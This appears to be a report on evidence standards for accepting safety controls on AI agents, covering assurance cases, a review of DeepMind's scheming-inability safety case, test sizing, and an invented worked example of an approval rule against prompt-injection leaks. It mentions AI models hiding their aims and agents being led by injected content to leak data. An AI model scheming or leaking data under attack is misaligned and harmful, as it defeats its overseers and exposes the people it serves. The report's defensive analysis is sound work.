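| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law, with these duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Tests of the whole system against thresholds set in advance | Harm stays below a level the provider chose |
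| October practices of NIST, NSA and CISA | Voluntary | Red-team tests before deployment, and a replay after an incident | The control resists the attacks tried and would have caught a past incident |
| SP 800-53A | In use for US federal systems | Tests of a control against its requirements | The control operates as specified |
| Abak's draft | Individual proposal | Records from each service, with an independent observer where one is claimed | A stop order arrived and took effect |
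| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary certification | Monitoring and audits of the management system | The company's process operates |
| NIST's identity project | Tenets published, practice guide to come | Example implementations with commercial products | The design can be built |
| NIST's overlays for agents | In preparation | A suitable selection of controls | The company has chosen controls that fit agents |
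| California's 2025 act | Law | A published framework that the developer follows | The developer has a stated approach |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls and an outside auditor | The company has made a commitment |

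## What should a standard require before accepting a control?

A stricter standard could require a vendor to show how much harm a control prevents, under which conditions and for how long. Current standards and laws don't require that much, but several research proposals from 2026 cover parts of it: what to measure, how to argue from the results to a conclusion, who should check the argument and when it stops being valid.

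### Protection, usefulness and upkeep

The Five-Plane engine passed tests against its own specification, but nobody has evaluated a full system built around it. Tallam proposes eleven metrics for that evaluation:

| Goal | Metric | What testers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Mediation coverage | Share of the design's seven intervention points at which the product can act |
| Safety | Threat foreclosure rate | Share of test attacks that the product stops |
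| Safety | Attenuation correctness | Share of delegation chains for which it works out the remaining authority correctly |
| Safety | Evidence completeness | How closely partial records pin down what the agent did |
| Utility | Latency overhead | Time added to each action |
| Utility | Escalation rate | Share of actions sent to a human |
| Utility | False-deny rate | Share of refusals that were mistakes |
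| Utility | Deployment enablement | Share of planned uses that a company can run on its real systems |
| Operability | Policy authoring complexity | How much policy a company must write for each protection |
| Operability | Operator burden | Extra staff and effort |
| Operability | Decision debuggability | Time needed to trace a disputed decision to its rule |

Only one of the four safety metrics, the threat foreclosure rate, measures prevented harm. The other three measure how fully a product matches the design, so a product could score perfectly on them and still stop few attacks.

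Tallam sets a target range for the escalation rate instead of minimising it. An agent that never asks for approval has too little supervision, and one that asks about everything exhausts the people who answer.

Deployment enablement is a weaker measure. Tallam expects good controls to raise it, because regulated companies won't deploy an agent without controls. But companies decide to deploy when they believe a control works, so a useless control with convincing marketing could also score well.

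Tallam would compare the Five-Plane design with four alternatives: ordinary access rules with data-loss filters, a policy engine that judges one request at a time, filters on the agent's inputs and outputs, and a design like CaMeL. The comparison doesn't include an agent with no control. It would help a company choose between products, but it leaves the same doubt as the Vioxx trial that had no placebo group. A standard should also require a run without any control, in an environment where the agent can't do real damage.

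### Claims, arguments and doubts

An assurance case connects a claim about a system to its evidence through an explicit argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) draws on 112 earlier studies to produce templates for such cases. For the office agent, the claim might be that the approval rule prevents leaks of customer data. The argument is that every outgoing message passes through the rule and that reviewers refuse the harmful ones. Supporting it requires testing every tool that can send something, to check that none bypasses the rule, and testing whether reviewers refuse harmful messages.

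The case should also list its assumptions, such as that the list of company addresses is accurate, and its defeaters, which are doubts that could overturn the conclusion. The calendar invitation was a defeater for the rule about email. The vendor has to remove each defeater, answer it with evidence or openly accept the risk.

Six outside reviewers tried out this approach on a published case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm while hiding its aims. The gaps they found suggest what a standard for agent controls could ask for:

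| What the reviewers found | What a standard could require |
|---|---|
| It was unclear whether the case had informed a decision to deploy | Name the decision that the case supports |
| The case didn't define "severe harm" | Define the harm and how much of it is acceptable |
| "AI model" might or might not include the scaffold, memory and tools | Describe the whole system that was tested |
| "Internal deployment" might extend to Google's roughly 185,000 employees | Say who will use the agent and for what |
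| Nothing said which observations would make the case invalid | List the changes and events that end it |
| Google DeepMind named doubts but didn't estimate their risk | Estimate each remaining risk and explain why it is acceptable |

The reviewers also looked for counter-examples to the argument's premises. One premise was that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. But in July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody was hiding anything. Testing Gemini more thoroughly wouldn't have exposed this weakness, because it was in the argument's premise.

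They judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked the abilities on Google DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in deployment. The same problem arises when a vendor relies on a test result to promise that an agent control will work in real offices.

This was a single review, and the reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe. They held the case to the standards for a deployment decision without knowing whether it had been used to make one. They attribute the gaps to the state of the field, not to Google DeepMind in particular. But most of the gaps are missing information, so a reader can confirm them without sharing the reviewers' judgement.

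The review took about four person-months. The reviewers say that with closer contact they could have returned the case to the developer early and asked for the missing information. They recommend that reviewers form their own view of the risks before reading the developer's. They also tried weighing the evidence formally, and found the exercise instructive but its output of little direct use. A standard therefore has little reason to require a numerical confidence score.

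### Stakes and independence

An agent that searches product manuals doesn't need the same evidence as one that pays bills. In the United Nations University report *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, Liu (2026) proposes that assurance should depend on risk. The risk factors are the agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of its data, whether people can undo its actions, the reach of its tools, its effects on the public or on people's rights, and whether it works across languages, jurisdictions or institutions. The views are Liu's own, not the university's policy.

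Liu also wants institutions to test the model together with its scaffold, and regulators to stop treating approval of a model as approval of any scaffold around it. This fits the test results in which the most resistant model on one scaffold was the least resistant on another.

Stakes can also determine the size of a test. A company can work out the highest attack success rate it can accept:

acceptable rate = harmful events it can tolerate per year ÷ attacks it expects per year

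Suppose a company expects 50 attacks a year and can tolerate one leak a year. The acceptable attack success rate is 2%, and showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3 ÷ 0.02, or 150, independent test cases with no successful attacks. If the agent pays bills and the company can tolerate only one theft in ten years, the acceptable rate is 0.2% and the test needs about 1,500 cases. The expected number of attacks is a guess, but writing it down lets others dispute it.

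Higher stakes also call for a more independent tester. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) gives the lowest grade to an agent or its operators reviewing themselves. The next grade goes to another team in the same organisation, the second-highest to an outside organisation that the audited company pays, and the highest to a third party such as a regulator. SOC 2 auditors and Common Criteria laboratories would get the second-highest grade, because their clients pay them.

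*AgentStripes* (2026), which rates the maturity of agents, records how strongly a result was checked separately from who checked it. The top rating requires a tester independent of both the developer and the assessor. If a language model answers the agent during a test, it must come from a different provider than the agent's own model, which reduces the chance that both share a blind spot. *AgentStripes* gives numerical credits for evidence but calls them uncalibrated, so a credit of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance that the control works.

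Independent testers make mistakes too. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a paper on software written by AI agents, argues that a builder's own tests shouldn't count as evidence for release. But when release depended on independent tests alone, they blocked correct programs, almost always because the tests were invalid. A standard therefore needs a way for vendors to challenge a result.

Several proposals let the weakest part of the evidence set the overall grade. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), if the assessor can't get adequate access to a stage, both that stage and the whole system get the lowest of four ratings. Averaging would be more forgiving, since five stages rated 4, 4, 4, 4 and 1 average 3.4, even if the stage rated 1 is the only one that blocks fraudulent payments. But when the weakest part sets the grade, a vendor gets no credit for improving anything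 else until it fixes that part.

### Where a claim stops

According to *AI-GRACE* (2026), an assurance requirement should state the claim, test method, acceptance criterion, population, workload, version and treatment of uncertainty. Testers must also use the real connections between the agent and its tools, not simulated ones.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) also describes what the evidence can't establish. To support the claim "every external action is logged", a company has to check its log against an independent record, and that record against the log. Even if the two match perfectly, some action may have bypassed both.

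*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, the survey about robots, proposes ending each evaluation with a bounded statement that has five parts: what the system can do, the conditions under which it can do it, the criteria it has met, the evidence and assumptions behind those findings, and the changes that would require restricting or retesting it. The format works equally well for software agents, and a buyer can compare each part with the conditions in its own office.

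### A ladder of evidence

The ladder below combines these proposals, and no standards body has adopted it. Each column is one of the four claims a vendor may make about a control, and each row is part of the minimum record.

| Record | It can be built | It meets its specification | It reduces harm in a test | It reduces harm across deployments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions | Code | Code and specification | Control, model, scaffold and tools | The same, for every site |
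| Configuration | Settings in the demonstration | Settings that the tests or proof cover | Policy, permissions and approval process | How these differ between sites |
| Threat model | None | Inputs and attempts to bypass the control | What attackers know, observe and may try, plus harm without an attacker | The same, with the attacks expected at real sites |
| Comparison | None | Correct output for each input | Same agent without the control | With and without the control at each site |
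| Sample | One working run | Number and source of the tests, or the proof's assumptions | Tasks, attacker goals and attempts per case | Number of sites and how testers chose them |
| Uncertainty | None | Upper bound on the error rate | Interval that allows for related cases | Interval for a new site |
| Tester | Developer | Developer, if others can rerun the tests | Depends on the stakes | Somebody who doesn't let the vendor pick the sites |
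| Excluded conditions | Every part that was simulated | Inputs and components left out | Models, tools and attacks not tried | Kinds of company not represented |

A company can rely on a result for its own model, tools and staff, but a standard that accepts a control for every company needs results from many sites.

| What the agent can do | Evidence a company should have before relying on the control |
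|---|---|
| Read material that isn't sensitive | Specification tests |
| Send messages or change records that people can restore | A measured reduction in harm with the company's own setup, in a test that others can rerun |
| Pay money, handle patient records or act irreversibly | The same measurement by an independent tester whose attackers know the control, then a monitored staged release |

The boundaries between these rows are a matter of judgement. For example, a message containing a trade secret belongs in the last row because nobody can take it back.

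### The approval rule on the ladder

Suppose the vendor of the office agent's approval rule asks for acceptance of three claims. All the numbers are invented.

The vendor first claims that version 2.1 of the rule holds every message, invitation and shared file addressed to an outsider until somebody approves it. A laboratory sends 3,000 generated items through the real mail, calendar and file services, and the rule handles all of them correctly. The upper bound on its error rate is 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%, for items generated this way. Engineers also confirm that the agent has no other way to reach outsiders, such as a browser. The standard accepts the claim for version 2.1 with those three services.

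The vendor then claims that the rule cuts successful attacks by 85%, because they fell from 40 in 100 to 6 in 100 in its own test. The laboratory repeats the comparison with attackers who know the rule and get ten attempts at each of 300 cases. Without the rule, attacks succeed in 150 cases. With it, they succeed in 45 cases (a 70% reduction) when reviewers handle at most 20 requests a day, and in 105 cases (a 30% reduction) when they handle 60.

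The 300 cases come from 100 user tasks, each with three attacker goals. With a correlation of 0.5 within a task, the effective sample is 150, so the 15% success rate with unhurried reviewers has a 95% interval of about 9% to 21%. The standard **narrows** the claim to this bounded statement:

| Part | Statement for the approval rule |
|---|---|
| Supported use | Reducing leaks caused by attacks on an office agent |
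| Conditions | Version 2.1, the tested model and scaffold, three outgoing services, no browser, at most 20 requests per reviewer per day |
| Criteria met | Attack success below 25%, a limit set before the test; 72% of ordinary tasks completed, against 80% without the rule |
| Evidence and assumptions | 300 cases with ten attempts each; attackers knew the rule; the list of company addresses is correct |
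| What ends it | A new model, scaffold or outgoing tool, a looser policy, busier reviewers, or a leak the rule should have stopped |

A company that expects 50 attacks a year and can tolerate one leak needs a leak rate of no more than 2%, so it would still reject the rule. It can work this out from the statement before it buys.

Finally, the vendor claims that the rule protects any company that installs it. Its evidence is that leaks fell at eight customers, all of them volunteers using the same scaffold. Even if testers had drawn the eight at random, eight successes would show with 95% confidence only that the rule helps at about 69% or more of such companies:

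0.05^(1/8) ≈ 69%

The claim does not meet the standard, though the rule may still work elsewhere. The vendor can resubmit the claim with evidence from a random sample of sites or keep selling the rule under the narrower statement.

### When acceptance should expire

An accepted claim can become untrue without anybody touching the control. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists changes that should trigger a review, including new models, tools, users, permissions and network connections, as well as incidents. Small changes may need only a few targeted tests. *AI-GRACE* likewise asks for tests that match the change, not a universal set. For the approval rule, this could mean:

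| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New or retrained model | The comparison with and without the rule |
| New scaffold | A check that every outgoing action still reaches the rule, then the comparison |
| New tool or connection | A search for ways around the rule, then cases that use the tool |
| Edited policy or address list | Specification tests of the edited part, and the comparison if the edit allows more |
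| More requests per reviewer | A test of reviewers with harmless imitations of bad requests |
| A leak or a new kind of attack | A replay, then fresh cases of the same kind |

A company may not know about a change. Lee and colleagues point out that providers can update a model without the knowledge of the businesses that build on it. A standard could require the vendor to fix the model's version by contract or get notice of changes. The company can then compare the identifiers in each run's record with the accepted ones. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* sets out this check for the model, the tools and the approval gate.

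AI companies now replace leading models within weeks, so fully testing every new one would be expensive. Suppose the model behind the office agent changes every six weeks, or about nine times a year, and a full test with human attackers costs $15,000. Running a full test after every change would cost $135,000 a year. Running a quick automated test of 100 cases after every change, at $200 per test, plus two full tests a year, would cost $31,800.

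The quick test only has to catch large changes. Suppose the accepted attack success rate is 15%, and 22 or more successes in 100 independent cases trigger a full test. If the rate is still 15%, the quick test will trigger a full test about 4% of the time. If the rate has doubled to 30%, it will trigger one 97% of the time. It would miss a rise to 20% about two times in three, so the company still needs the scheduled full tests.

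Saved attacks can also make a new model look safer than it is, because testers developed them against the old one. The quick test should therefore include running them against the new model without the rule. If they rarely succeed even then, the testers need new attacks.

Lee and colleagues suggest showing that an updated system does not perform significantly worse than its previous version. This takes little effort, but small losses can add up. If attack success starts at 15% and rises by one percentage point at each of ten updates, it reaches 25%, even though no single comparison looks alarming. Testers should compare each update with the version that the standard originally accepted.

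Standards also need to set a sensible margin for "no worse". In Lee and colleagues' example, an AI system replaces one of two people who score bids for government contracts. On 200 synthetic bids, inconsistency averaged 3.0% with two people and 2.8% with one person and the AI, and the acceptance threshold was 5%. It isn't clear whether that threshold applies to the inconsistency rate or to the difference between the two rates. If it applies to the difference, the setup with the AI could have passed with 8% inconsistency, nearly three times the two-person rate.

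When acceptance lapses, the company can keep the agent running by staying on the old model, or by letting the agent draft messages but not send them until the new test is finished. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* similarly proposes lowering a system's trust level when its evidence expires or its monitoring stops.

### The case for provisional acceptance

Strict requirements can delay a safeguard that would have helped. Suppose an agent already in use leaks data four times a month, and a new control has an even chance of halving the leaks and otherwise does nothing. If testing takes three months, waiting for the result costs an average of three leaks:

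4 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 3

In such a case, it makes sense to accept the control provisionally on a reference implementation alone. The company should first check that the code runs with its systems and doesn't block too much work or open a new way in for attackers. It can then collect the missing evidence while using the control, for example by introducing it in randomly chosen teams.

This argument holds only if the agent gets no new powers as a result. A company that trusts a control may give the agent more to do, and total harm can then rise even if the control works. In the invented results for the approval rule, 100 attacks cause 50 leaks without the rule and 15 with it. If the company then lets the agent handle five times as much outside mail, and five times as many attacks arrive, there are 75 leaks even with the rule. Summer Yue similarly moved her agent from a toy inbox to her real one.

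Tallam's argument that good controls make more deployments possible is therefore also a reason to demand strong evidence for them. Provisional acceptance should be enough for adding a control to an existing agent, but a company that wants to use the control to justify a more powerful agent should have to show a measured reduction in harm.

Provisional labels also tend to last. Most internet standards never left the lower grade of Proposed Standard. Acceptance based on a reference implementation should therefore end automatically, perhaps after 90 days, unless the vendor supplies results.

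### The cost to small developers

A review like the one Google DeepMind's case received would occupy a four-person company for a month. Liu warns that institutions with strong engineering teams could end up with reliable agents while others depend on systems they can't inspect. If only large vendors have the resources to get their controls accepted, buyers may also lose good controls from small vendors.

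A small developer can reduce the cost of evidence by making a narrower claim. It can seek acceptance for one model and two tools, and needs results from 29 companies only if it makes a claim about companies in general. *AgentStripes* also recognises tests that a developer runs itself, which cost much less than hiring a laboratory, as long as anyone can repeat them.

Liu recommends shared test environments and open reference scaffolds that poorer institutions can inspect and adapt. Institutions would split the cost, but any mistake in a shared component would be passed on to everyone who uses it, so these components need more thorough testing than a single company's own code.

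### Tuning to the test and secret test items

Once acceptance depends on a test, vendors will tune their products to it, as some already do with tests of security products. A laboratory can expose this by keeping some cases secret and publishing the scores on public and secret cases separately. If the two sets are equally difficult, a control that stops 99% of the public attacks but only 70% of the secret ones was probably tuned to the public ones.

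The compromise suggested for security products would also work here. Vendors would see the method before the test and the attacks afterwards. The laboratory should also announce the scoring rule and pass mark in advance. It has to retire every case it shows to a vendor, so it must keep paying for new ones to keep the test secret.

The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case accept that some evidence must stay confidential, but they want developers to state that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. A rule that gives the lowest rating when access is inadequate would keep vendors from gaining by withholding bad results.

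### Do deterministic controls need less evidence?

Vendors of permission engines can argue that fixed rules don't need all this testing. If they can prove that a control meets its specification, a standard should let them skip repeated specification tests until the code or one of the proof's assumptions changes.

The argument is weaker for the claim that the control reduces harm. Lee and colleagues give the example of deducing that a system with no external network access can't send sensitive data out. The conclusion follows from the premise, but the premise was false in Anthropic's security tests. Somebody has to try to reach the internet from inside the system before relying on the deduction, and try again after every change to the network.

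A deterministic control still needs evidence, mostly about whether every action reaches it, whether its labels and address lists are correct, whether its policy covers the right harms, and how much ordinary work it blocks. Some of these checks take seconds, such as trying to load an outside web page, but measuring lost work requires a few hundred ordinary tasks. A control that uses a language model to write or interpret its rules, as Progent does, needs the comparison repeated with each new model.
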